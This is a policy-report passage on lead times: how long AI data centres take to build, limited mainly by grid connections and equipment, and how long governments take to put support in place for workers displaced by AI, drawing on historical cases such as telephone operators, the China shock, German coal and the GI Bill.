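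China has built long-distance transmission lines much faster than the United States. The state-owned State Grid started work in January 2016 on the Changji–Guquan line, which runs about 3,300 kilometres from Xinjiang to Anhui, and brought it into service in September 2019. That period excludes planning and approval, so it is comparable only to the construction phase of an American project. Even so, it is shorter than the time an American developer typically spends getting permits.

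Nuclear plants show a similar gap. China began building its first Hualong One reactor, at Fuqing, in May 2015, and it entered commercial operation in January 2021, less than six years later. Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, took just over ten years, from March 2013 to July 2023. Many AI companies hope to use small modular reactors, which would be largely prefabricated in factories. The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026), an article by a law firm, estimates that these reactors are five to ten years away even with faster permits and construction. New reactors can therefore help American planners whose readiness dates fall in the mid-2030s or later, but hardly any with earlier dates.

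### Which part sets the date

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the date for the whole project. Suppose a developer decides at the end of 2026 to build a 1 GW campus. Preparing the site and building will take three years. The transformers will take two and a half, and the developer orders them at the outset. The grid connection will take five, which lies between the US average and the Northern Virginia figure. All three can proceed at once, so:

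**campus lead time = the longest of (3, 2.5, 5) = 5 years**

The transformers arrive in mid-2029, the building is ready at the end of 2029, and the campus starts operating at the end of 2031. The chips take only six months to arrive, so the developer can order them in mid-2031. If it ordered them in 2026, they would sit unused for years while Nvidia released better ones.

The table shows what happens when one part of the plan changes.

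| Change to the plan | Building ready after | Transformers arrive after | Grid connected after | Campus ready after | Part that sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 2.5 years | 5 years | **5 years** | Grid connection |
| Building takes a year less | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | **5** | Grid connection |
| Transformers take four years | 3 | 4 | 5 | **5** | Grid connection |
| Developer orders transformers three years late | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | **5.5** | Transformers |
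| Connection takes a year less | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | **4** | Grid connection |
| Connection takes three years less | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | **3** | Building |

Finishing the building a year sooner gains nothing, because it then stands empty for three years instead of two. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, excluding computing equipment. At 8% interest, a finished one-gigawatt building would cost about $1.1 billion for each year it stood idle.

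The building has two years of slack, so construction could start at the end of 2028 and still finish on time. Most developers would want to keep some of that slack, since contractors run late and skilled workers may be scarce, but paying extra to build faster would be a waste of money.

Transformers will arrive well before they are needed if the developer orders them at the start. A cautious developer might prefer to wait until the utility has finished its studies and the project looks certain. If that takes three years, the transformers will arrive six months after the grid connection is ready and delay the project.

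Shortening the connection helps only until something else becomes the slowest part. In the last row of the table, the connection takes three years less, but the campus is ready only two years sooner because the building now finishes last. A compressed plan can also be delayed in more ways. If the building and the connection are both due after three years, and each has a 70% chance of being on time, there is only a 49% chance that both will be, assuming their delays are unrelated. In the original plan, a late building would have delayed the campus only if it was very late.

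### Building power on site

Because the grid connection sets the completion date, the measures worth paying for are those that shorten or avoid the wait for it. The most common way to avoid the wait is to generate electricity on site. A large new gas turbine would not help in this example because it would arrive a year after the grid connection, so developers buy smaller or older machines.

Noble estimates a lead time of 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines, which would fit within the three years that the building takes. Some of these turbines are converted jet engines. In April 2026 Crusoe ordered 13 of them, totaling 650 megawatts, from the American company ProEnergy. Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* reports that ProEnergy can have a trailer-mounted unit running within 30 days after it arrives on site. The 30 days don't include the wait for delivery,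 and by October 2025 makers of such turbines were already scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030.

Gas engines are another substitute. The Finnish company Wärtsilä has taken orders for about 3 GW of them from US data centres since spring 2025. Some developers have gone back to industrial boilers and steam turbines (Robb 2026, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*).

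Buyers can also shorten the wait by taking over another company's order. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for orders that a Texas company, OnePwr, had placed two years earlier and apparently couldn't finance, according to the Legal 500 article. The deal covers gas generators with up to 1.7 GW of output, along with engineering and construction. Delivery should take another two years, compared with a lead time of about four years for a new order.

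Used turbines arrive sooner and cost less than new ones. Reuters reports prices per megawatt of about $1.5 to 1.7 million for a well-maintained used turbine, $1.3 million for a refurbished one and $2 to 2.5 million for a new one. Two small used turbines recently sold for $12.5 million together, when new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. However, Tenorio warns that overhauled turbines can have unclear maintenance histories, little working life left and weak servicing, and that converted jet engines may not suit continuous work. Few used turbines are for sale, and Noor Qureshi of the research firm Enverus thinks the second-hand market is unlikely to make up for much of the delay in getting new ones.

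On-site generation needs its own permits and attracts opposition, because the generators burn gas or diesel near people's homes. In July 2025 the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, issued a permit for 15 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, while community groups accused the company of already running many more without authorisation. Developers who generate power on site to avoid a queue may therefore still have to wait for an emissions permit.

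### Buying a place in line

A developer can also pay a factory to hold a production slot before it knows what it will build. According to pv magazine, some firms now buy transformer slots at a premium before they have settled on a site. One developer reportedly paid $25 million to reserve a future turbine delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a small sum for a 1 GW campus, and it removes the risk of ordering late, shown in the fourth row of the table. If the project falls through, the developer may lose the fee unless it can sell the slot.

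But a reservation doesn't increase the factory's output, so it moves one buyer forward in the queue and others back. The head of the association of US rural electricity cooperatives told Reuters that its members face unprecedented lead times and surging prices, and that some are now buying refurbished turbines. A developer can sensibly pay for a better place in the queue, but a national planner who adds up the time each developer saved will overestimate how much sooner the country gets its capacity.

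### The 122-day data centre

According to Epoch AI, xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. xAI avoided the slowest steps by fitting the data centre into a disused factory in Memphis, so it had no shell to build, and by using gas turbines for much of its power. Rapid fitting-out could then make a difference. People often cite Colossus as proof that lead times depend on determination, but that is only partly true, even for construction.

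The same speed would help little with the campus in the example, which needs a new building and a gigawatt from the grid. Colossus 2, with about ten times the power of an ordinary large data centre, was a closer comparison, and xAI projected 12 months for it.

### Accepting interruptions, and faster studies

Data centres can often connect sooner if they accept an interruptible connection. The grid may already have room for them on all but a few days a year, and the long wait is for the equipment needed to cover those days. PJM now proposes three such services. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), customers would have to show that they can cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.

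The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central US, offers an interruptible service that customers can use for up to seven years while they wait for uninterrupted supply. It also proposes a service for customers who need no new grid equipment, under which it would cut their supply to zero whenever the local price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. A company training a model could perhaps pause the work for an afternoon, but one running models for users would need backup generators, which also have lead times.

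The US government is trying to speed up grid connections for large electricity users. On 18 June 2026 FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend or reform their rules for these users within 60 days. It asked for faster studies, protection for other customers from upgrade costs, clearer rules for users with their own generators, and services for flexible users. FERC believes operators should be able to finish a large user's transmission study in 60 to 90 days, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

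National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders changed no rules by themselves and don't apply outside the six operators' regions. They therefore don't cover the main Texas grid. The operators have now replied with proposals. PJM proposes to study new data centres and new power plants together in a single 12-month cycle, which it expects to be twice as fast as the present process. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027.

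A developer who applied in that first window would get its study results around the end of 2028 at the earliest, and the utility would still have to order transformers and build the substation. For the example campus, with a decision at the end of 2026, the reform could shorten the studies but is unlikely to cut the connection time from five years to three. Developers planning to be ready in the mid-2030s have more to gain.

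ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern states, has proposed that customers who need an uninterrupted supply bring new generating capacity with them. This could lengthen the critical path, because a developer who chose a large gas turbine would have to wait five or six years for it, even if the power lines were ready in three.

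## How long labour policies and training take to put in place

The slowest parts of a labour programme to put in place are laws, software and experienced staff, and their lead times vary even more than those of the slowest parts of a data centre, such as substations and turbines. In 2020 the quickest American state paid its first claim under a new unemployment programme three days after Congress created it. Britain's largest welfare reform began in 2010, and the government was still closing the last of the old benefits in 2026.

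A full response to job losses has five steps: a legislature passes a law, a treasury finds the money, an agency builds the system that decides who qualifies and pays them, people enrol, and some of them retrain. The durations of these steps mostly add up, because a ministry can hardly write payment software before it knows the rules, or enrol people before the software works. Data centre projects can overlap more of their steps. For example, a developer can order transformers while contractors put up the building.

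### Emergency payments in 2020

On 27 March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law, which created three temporary unemployment programmes for the states to run. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), states took an average of 25 days after the law passed to first pay a $600 weekly supplement to other unemployment benefits, 38 days to first pay a new benefit for self-employed people and others outside ordinary unemployment insurance, and 50 days to first pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits to people who had used theirs up.

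States and territories agreed quickly, with 53 of the 59 signing up within two days. The auditors blamed the delays on outdated software and too few staff, and state officials also cited late and unclear federal guidance. New claims had also risen to ten times their earlier level within three weeks. The supplement was probably quickest because states only had to add a fixed sum to payments they were already making. But the slowest programme also served people the states had on file, so having a list of claimants doesn't guarantee fast payment.

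The date of the first payment is a poor guide to when most people get their money. Wisconsin began paying the benefit for the self-employed on 21 May and had paid fewer than 1,000 people by the end of the month, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. The auditors examined 12 states closely, and none of the nine with usable data met the normal standard of paying 87% of first claims for that benefit within 21 days. Many states also skipped required checks. The auditors estimated that at least $39.2 billion in improper payments, including fraud, might go undetected.

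These lead times are still short, and political conditions were unusually favourable because nobody disputed that people had lost their jobs or why. If AI reduces office employment over several years while economists argue about the cause, a legislature is unlikely to act within weeks.

### Replacing old benefit software

States could have paid unemployment benefits faster in 2020 with better systems, but those take years to build. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, covers replacement projects in eight states, only two of which had finished. Maine took from 2012 to 2018 and spent $90 million, and Pennsylvania took from 2015 to 2021 and spent $32 million on its benefits and appeals systems. The other states planned to take two to seven years, although Ohio had no completion date for its benefits system. The six years that Maine and Pennsylvania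 needed are a safer basis for planning.

Sharing the work did not reliably help. Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota jointly hired a contractor, but it never delivered a working system that satisfied them. The group broke up, and only Wyoming was left when the new system went live in 2019.

States have been slow to replace outdated unemployment insurance systems, even after the failures of 2020. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 but took back $1 billion in 2023. In June 2023, 34 of the 53 states and territories that run unemployment insurance still used outdated software for benefits, taxes or both, according to Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023). Wisconsin's system was overwhelmed by 8.8 million claims. More than five years later, Wisconsin Public Radio (2025) reported that the state couldn't finish replacing it without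 more funding, although the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2025) lists $109 million of federal money for its modernisation projects.

National agencies are not obviously quicker. In 2019 GAO named the ten critical federal systems that most needed replacing, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three, according to GAO's *Information Technology*. AI coding tools may shorten future projects, but the states in GAO's study also reported trouble with staffing, contracts, management and money, which faster programming wouldn't solve.

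### Universal Credit

Universal Credit merges six British benefits for people of working age into one monthly payment, which now goes to about 8 million households. Universal Credit's first two completion dates come from the National Audit Office (2018), which audits the British government, and the later ones come from *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026), a history written for the Institute for Government, a think tank.

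| Date of the plan | Planned completion |
|---|---|
| 2010 | October 2017 |
| 2016 | March 2022 |
| During the pandemic | December 2024 |
| Late 2022 | 2029 for the last group |
| November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Later in 2026 |

The last postponement gave vulnerable claimants more time to move, as Markson (2026), in *Universal Credit migration deadline extended as transition nears end*, explains.

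Parliament took almost two and a half years to pass all the legislation for Universal Credit. Ministers had announced the programme before anyone had planned it in detail, and the department started on the software before all the legislation had passed. In February 2013 the department all but started again. A year later fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, compared with almost a million in the original timetable.

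The 2026 date overstates how long newly unemployed people waited for the new system. The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) dates the nationwide launch for new claims to 2018, eight years after the start. Most of the work since then has been moving people from the old benefits, which a ministry adding a new payment for displaced workers wouldn't need to do.

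Some of the delay also had little to do with building the system. The department was cutting 39,000 jobs and running 11 other major projects. It halted development during the pandemic, and it could not move large numbers of claimants to Universal Credit until Parliament lifted a 10,000-person cap in July 2022. The government chose the 2029 date partly because slower progress would save money on paper. Large reforms that a government announces before planning them could therefore face similar delays, but Universal Credit's timeline is a poor forecast for a small, simple benefit.

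Even when a benefits system works, a ministry can't assume that everyone who qualifies will enrol. The National Audit Office's *One in five legacy benefit claimants not switching to Universal Credit* reports that 21% of the people told to switch never claimed Universal Credit, and they lost their old benefits. Those who do claim wait five weeks for a first payment unless they take an advance, which they have to repay. The United States may have a similar gap. Unemployment claims there have not risen along with unemployment in 2026, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

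### Germany's short-time work scheme

Under Kurzarbeit, a German employer cuts its workers' hours instead of dismissing staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. When the financial crisis hit in 2008, Germany already had the law, the agency and employers who knew how to apply. The government mainly had to relax the conditions and let firms use the scheme for longer. By mid-2009, the scheme covered about 1.5 million workers.

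AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits Kurzarbeit with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in that crisis. Other things also helped, including agreements that let employers run down their staff's saved overtime. The case is still strong evidence about lead times, since Germany had built its scheme long before and could therefore expand it within months.

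Kurzarbeit suits a temporary fall in demand. If AI permanently takes over part of a firm's work, shorter hours only postpone the layoffs, unless staff use the time to train for other work. Germany has therefore passed laws in 2019, 2020 and 2024 that extended its subsidies for training inside companies. According to the OECD, the newest benefit replaces 60 to 67% of net pay while employees train to stay with the same company. Structural change must affect at least 20% of the staff, the course must last at least 120 hours, and the employer needs an agreement with its workforce. Negotiating that agreement takes time, so firms that expect to use the benefit should start before they have staff to spare.

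### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The United States has offered it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers under 50 had to take training to get the programme's extended unemployment benefits. Those aged 50 or over could instead take a new job and receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

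Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect, comparing people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Their data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They also made the same comparison among workers whose applications to the programme had failed and subtracted the result, because the rules for disability insurance change at 50 too.

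Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. That advantage disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who had earned about $68,600. Most of the extra earnings came from returning to work about three months sooner. The government also gained money overall, because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

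Wage insurance therefore works quickly and needs no courses or teachers. The US would still need a new law to use it for AI, because the existing one covers only jobs lost to trade. A larger doubt is whether it would work in a wave of layoffs, since the subsidy gets people to accept a job sooner, which helps only if there are jobs to accept. The researchers caution that their calculation might not hold if a much larger share of displaced workers were eligible. Wage insurance also didn't lead more people to change industry.

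A smaller study of the same programme in Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), found that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, there is a stronger case for the measure with the shorter lead time, at least for older workers.

### Training courses and the people who run them

A course itself can be short. Britain's Skills Bootcamps, which began in 2020, last up to 16 weeks and end with a job interview. Ascendium's *What we have learned and still need to learn about sectoral training* reports that a 15-week information technology course run by the New York training provider Per Scholas raised participants' earnings by about $6,000 a year.

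Per Scholas offers sector-based training, which prepares people for particular jobs in an industry that is short of staff. Randomised trials, which assign places by chance, have found large and lasting effects for several such programmes. Year Up is a full-time, year-long course for disadvantaged young adults. In a trial of 2,544 people aged 18 to 24, it raised average earnings in the seventh year by 30%, or $8,251, according to Social Programs That Work. In San Antonio, Project QUEST raised earnings by 20% in the ninth year and 15% in the eleventh, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial*.

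Successful sector-based training programmes are difficult to copy. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* covers WorkAdvance, a trial in which four providers ran the same model from 2011 to 2013, with 2,564 people in the study. Four to eight years after people joined, only Per Scholas had raised average earnings by a statistically significant amount, according to MDRC, a social policy research organisation. Per Scholas was the most experienced of the four. Two others were new to sector-based training, and their early results were better for people who enrolled later.

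Good training therefore takes much longer to set up than the course itself lasts. A government that funds thousands of places in the middle of a crisis will get many inexperienced providers, whose first students may gain little. It can instead fund fewer places early, so that providers have a few years' practice by the time they need to expand. The risk, as with any training in particular skills, is that providers spend those years learning to teach skills that turn out not to be needed.

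These trials mostly enrolled people on low incomes. Public retraining in the US generally does too, according to Brookings, a research organisation. A 50-year-old accountant with a mortgage can't easily study full time for a year and may not accept the entry-level job that follows.

### Retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs

The most direct evidence on these workers comes from courses the US government funds under its main workforce law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who trained between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. According to an abstract of the study, the data cover 1.9 million periods of training. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most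 of that increase came from moving into less exposed occupations.

Training people to work with AI looks less promising. In an earlier version of the study, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that exposed workers who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who took more general training.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analyses more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 from the same federal programme, and its findings are much less encouraging. Participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their wages rose, but perhaps only because people who have just lost a job tend to recover some of their pay even without retraining.

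Unlike the first study, the second measures exposure by how routine an occupation's tasks are. This is a poor guide to what AI can do, since AI can do legal research, much of which isn't routine. The first study also has a comparison group, which makes it better evidence that training raised pay. However, people weren't assigned to training at random, and those who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't.

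For planning, the timing of the gains matters more than this dispute. The earlier version attributes them to the most recent years, when employers were struggling to fill jobs. A ministry retraining many people displaced by AI at once would be doing so in a weaker job market. It should budget for returns closer to $1,000 a quarter than $3,000, and possibly lower.

### Notice before a layoff

The WARN Act requires US employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice before a plant closure or mass layoff. Someone who started a 15-week course on the day of the notice would still be studying more than six weeks after losing the job, and few people can start that quickly. The notice gives a worker enough time to apply for an existing benefit. It would be long enough to create a new one only if the legislature acted almost at once, because the slower programmes of 2020 took most of 60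 days to get from the law to a first payment.

Longer notice of dismissal might help people find work. In Sweden, many employees gain the right to longer notice at 55, and Cederlöf and co-authors compared workers dismissed just before and just after that age. Those with longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, probably because it is easier to look for a job while still in one. The evidence concerns older workers, and employers must pay wages for the extra months even if they have no work for the employee. But a government could extend notice by changing one law, without setting up a new programme or payment system.

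Layoff notices also don't help people whom employers never hire, because a firm that shrinks by leaving junior posts empty may never have to file one. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson cited a study that found falling employment among workers aged 22 to 26 in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and remote customer service. The decline had been growing since 2025.

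### How far ahead employers plan

Many firms set hiring budgets a year at a time, but workers take much longer than that to become experienced. Firms also have reasons to spend too little on training. According to the OECD, they worry that trained staff will leave and are unsure of the return.

Suppose a firm has 50 experienced engineers, of whom ten leave each year. It recruits ten juniors a year, who take five years to become experienced. Because AI now does much of the junior work, it hires no juniors from 2027 to 2029. The firm still has 50 experienced engineers at the end of 2031, because the juniors hired from 2022 to 2026 replace those who leave. No juniors become experienced in the next three years, so by the end of 2034 the firm has only 20 experienced engineers. Even if it starts recruiting again in 2030, the first new juniors won't be experienced until 2035.

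The firm has in effect bet that AI will do much of its senior engineers' work by about 2032. If it is right, it will have saved years of junior salaries. If AI can do only the junior work by then, the firm will be short of people to check and direct it. It could hire experienced engineers from its rivals, unless they have cut recruitment too. The same trade-off applies to the electricians who wire data centres, whose apprenticeships also take years.

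A cheaper hedge is to keep hiring some juniors. If the firm recruited five a year instead of none, it would have 35 experienced engineers at the end of 2034 rather than 20. It would pay for 15 juniors it might not need, but it could stop or expand recruitment as the evidence improved.

### How long the steps take together

The table adds up the time a ministry would need to start paying displaced workers and offer them a 15-week course. It uses two and a half years for the Universal Credit legislation, six years for software in Maine and Pennsylvania, 38 days for states to start the new benefit in 2020, and a month for an emergency law. It assumes that good courses already exist. The last row uses the illustrative distribution for office-worker displacement, which gives a probability of 10% by the end of 2029, 25% by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2036.

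| Step | Emergency law, existing system | Ordinary law, existing system | Ordinary law, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law and find the money | 1 month | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Prepare the payment system | 38 days | 38 days | 6 years |
| Enrol people and pay them | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Train them | 15 weeks | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| **Total** | **About 6 months** | **About 3 years** | **About 9 years** |
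| Ready if work starts at the end of 2026 | Mid-2027 | End of 2029 | Late 2035 |
| Chance that displacement comes first | Well under 10% | 10% | About 45% |

A simpler law would take less than two and a half years, and an agency can write some of the software while a bill is in parliament. Universal Credit overlapped these steps but still took eight years to open to new claimants nationwide. The training course is the longest step only where the law and the payment system take weeks. In the other two cases, it adds less than four months to totals of three and nine years.

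The last two columns support the warning by Sarma and colleagues that help for workers takes years to build. A ministry that already has the law and a working payment system could follow their other advice to wait for observed effects and still pay people within a month or two. A ministry that has neither would leave workers without help for most of a decade if it waited. How long a government can wait therefore depends on the country as well as on AI timelines, and a government with a modern benefit system can wait much longer than one that still has to replace software from the 1970s.

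## Warning and adjustment times in past changes to work

A government that has neither the law nor the payment system it needs may take about nine years to get help to displaced workers. Whether that is too slow depends on how much warning it gets and how long people need help after they lose their jobs. Four past changes give some idea of both.

| | US telephone operators | Chinese imports to the US | German coal | US soldiers after 1945 |
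|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Two to three years in each city | Years of warning about the trade, almost none about the harm | 11 years for the last mines, up to 18 for coal power | Return certain, date unknown |
| **Planning for workers** | Informal, shortly before the change | None specific to it | Decades before the last closure | Three to four years before |
| **Speed of job loss** | Overnight in each city, nearly 60 years nationally | About two decades | Six decades | Mostly within a year |
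| **Recovery** | Quick for new entrants, incomplete after ten years for older operators | Over ten years for places, longer for many workers | Incomplete in the Ruhr | Within about two years |
| **Who bore the cost** | Older operators | Lower-paid factory workers | Mainly taxpayers | Taxpayers, and women who lost wartime jobs |

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard until telephone companies installed mechanical switches and customers began to dial for themselves.

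Inventors built the first automatic telephone switching system in the early 1890s, but it compared poorly with human operators on cost and performance. AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, didn't start recommending automatic switching for large cities until 1917. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that 32% of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and that it finished converting in 1978.

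That national trend would have been of little use to a local planner. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The useful warning was the local company's decision to convert, which came two to three years before the change. In that time the company had to get regulators' approval, prepare the equipment, hand out dial telephones and draw up new directories. Engineers then moved the wires across in a few minutes.

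Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 smaller cities that converted by 1940 with almost 2,600 that didn't, before and after the change. The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Nearly all of them were white, American-born women, and the conversion removed almost 2% of that group's jobs.

Young women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have a job. Among those aged 16 to 25 who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and in restaurant work by 0.8. The employment result is somewhat uncertain, because the data only just rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs, and they can't exclude a 10% change in wages.

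Women who already worked as operators did worse. Most women changed their surname on marriage, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,500 operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and both groups with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Among all who still worked, typical pay in their occupations was about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been.

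A US Women's Bureau survey of 78 displaced telephone operators found that 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and ended up on lower wages.

Staff turnover probably kept the losses down. AT&T's internal memos describe up to 40% of operators leaving each year. At that rate, 36% of an exchange's staff would still be there after two years and 22% after three, so a company could have made most of its cuts by not permanently replacing people who left, though it would have needed temporary staff until the day of the change. But the women who stayed longest had often made a career of the job, and they had the most to lose.

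The later entrants also depended on other employers. In the cities hit hardest by the first years of the Great Depression, employment did fall after the conversion.

### Factory workers and Chinese imports

Economists usually date the surge in Chinese exports from 1992, when China widened its market reforms. Two later steps were public well in advance. In 2000 the US passed a law making its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. The Cato Institute's *China Shock* notes that joining required the approval of all 142 members.

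Governments therefore knew the trade was coming, but few people foresaw what it would do. Most economists expected modest losses spread thinly across the country, because they assumed workers would move to other industries and regions. The best-known study to show otherwise appeared in 2013, 12 years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Factory jobs had been visibly disappearing for years, but nobody had shown how much imports contributed or how heavily the losses fell on particular places. By 2013 the surge was over, since China's share of the American market had levelled off around 2010, according to Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*.

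These economists compared American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. A zone that made furniture or textiles was more exposed to Chinese imports than one that made aircraft. American demand for imports could have changed for reasons unrelated to China, so they based their estimates on China's exports to eight other rich countries. Their results show how much worse the more exposed zones did than the less exposed ones, but don't measure how many jobs the whole country lost.

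Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021) found that 86% of the lost factory employment showed up as a lower overall employment rate, and that the damage was still there in 2019. Trade Adjustment Assistance was already in place, and its wage insurance helped eligible older workers, but its effect on average income in the exposed areas was "vanishingly small". Having a programme ready isn't enough if it reaches few of the people affected.

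Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, linked census and payroll records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows their estimates for a zone with exposure one standard deviation above the average, as percentage-point differences from an average zone. The first three rows divide jobs by the working-age population in 2000, and the last row divides them by the population at the time.

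| Effect since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019, exposed places had lost factory jobs equal to about one factory worker in seven. They had more than replaced these jobs with other work, but the recovery began only after 2010, and most of the rapid growth came after 2014. Their employment rate was still lower because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. The estimated effect on the employment rate is imprecise, and by 2019 an effect of zero can't be ruled out.

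The new jobs went largely to people who had been too young to work in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many of these jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and they often paid poorly.

Among people who had worked in factories in 2000, the employment rate in exposed zones was about 1 percentage point lower by 2010 and had mostly caught up by 2019. Many had moved into local service jobs, and fewer than expected had left for other areas. Workers who started in the best-paid third had largely regained well-paid jobs by 2019. Those in the lower two-thirds were less likely to have moved up, even if they had stayed in manufacturing.

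The size of these effects is disputed. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that correcting problems in the earlier estimates tends to cut them by more than half. If that is right, fewer people were harmed than the first studies implied, but that wouldn't by itself show that those who were harmed recovered sooner.

### German coal

Governments subsidised hard coal mining in Germany to slow its decline. In 1957 West German hard coal mines employed about 600,000 people, most of them in the Ruhr. Pits began to close the next year, as oil and imported coal undercut them. In 2007, with some 30,000 miners left, the government, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidised mining by 2018. The last mine, in Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

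Eleven years' notice worked for Germany's underground miners because they could retire from about the age of 50 on bridging payments, while younger miners moved to other pits or retrained. Companies made almost no compulsory redundancies. Taxpayers covered the cost through subsidies of well over €100 billion over the decades. The region has done less well than the miners, and its unemployment is still above the German average.

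Germany then used a similar approach for coal-fired power. The government appointed a commission in June 2018, and two years later parliament passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The law came with up to €40 billion for the coal regions and bridging payments for older workers. IZA's *Coal phase out in 2030* puts coal mining employment at 9,960 in 2020, so the regional funding comes to up to about €4 million per mining job, although most of it is for new industries and infrastructure.

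In 2022 the government and the energy company RWE agreed to bring the coal exit forward from 2038 to 2030 in the Rhineland, the largest of these regions. Someone who was 50 in 2020 would then be 60 at the exit instead of 68. Haywood, Janser and Koch had estimated in a 2021 version of their study that moving the whole exit from 2038 to 2030 would raise the cost to workers by a third if the government did nothing to offset it.

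In *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization*, Haywood, Janser and Koch (2024) projected the lifetime cost of losing a mining job, rather than comparing places. They used a model of job search fitted to the employment histories of everyone in Germany. Lower pay and less secure work accounted for more of the cost than unemployment, which contributed little. They estimated that wage insurance would remove 80 to 99% of the loss. In a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, they argue that Germany could organise the coal phase-out more cheaply than it does now.

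If they are right, better support could replace part of the 18 years' notice. Governments probably can't give that much notice of changes driven by AI, which would make better support more important.

### Returning soldiers

American planners during the Second World War faced the problem this report is about. They knew that millions of soldiers would come home looking for work, but not when. They could also learn from a recent failure after the First World War, when the government sent soldiers home with $60 and a train ticket. In 1932, thousands of unemployed veterans marched on Washington.

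The National Resources Planning Board, a White House agency, was publishing ideas for postwar employment in 1941, before the US entered the war. In July 1942 it brought together a group to plan for demobilisation, and the group reported a year later. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, drafted a single bill in the winter of 1943–44, and President Roosevelt signed it as the GI Bill in June 1944. It offered veterans tuition and living costs for up to four years of study, guaranteed loans, and $20 a week for up to a year if they had no job.

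Allied commanders had assumed that Japan would hold out for about 18 months after Germany's defeat, but it surrendered after three. The law to help returning soldiers was ready 14 months before the surrender. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to about 3 million a year later. If Congress had started planning only after the surrender and taken just as long from the first planning group to the signature, the help would have arrived in 1947, when most soldiers had been home for over a year.

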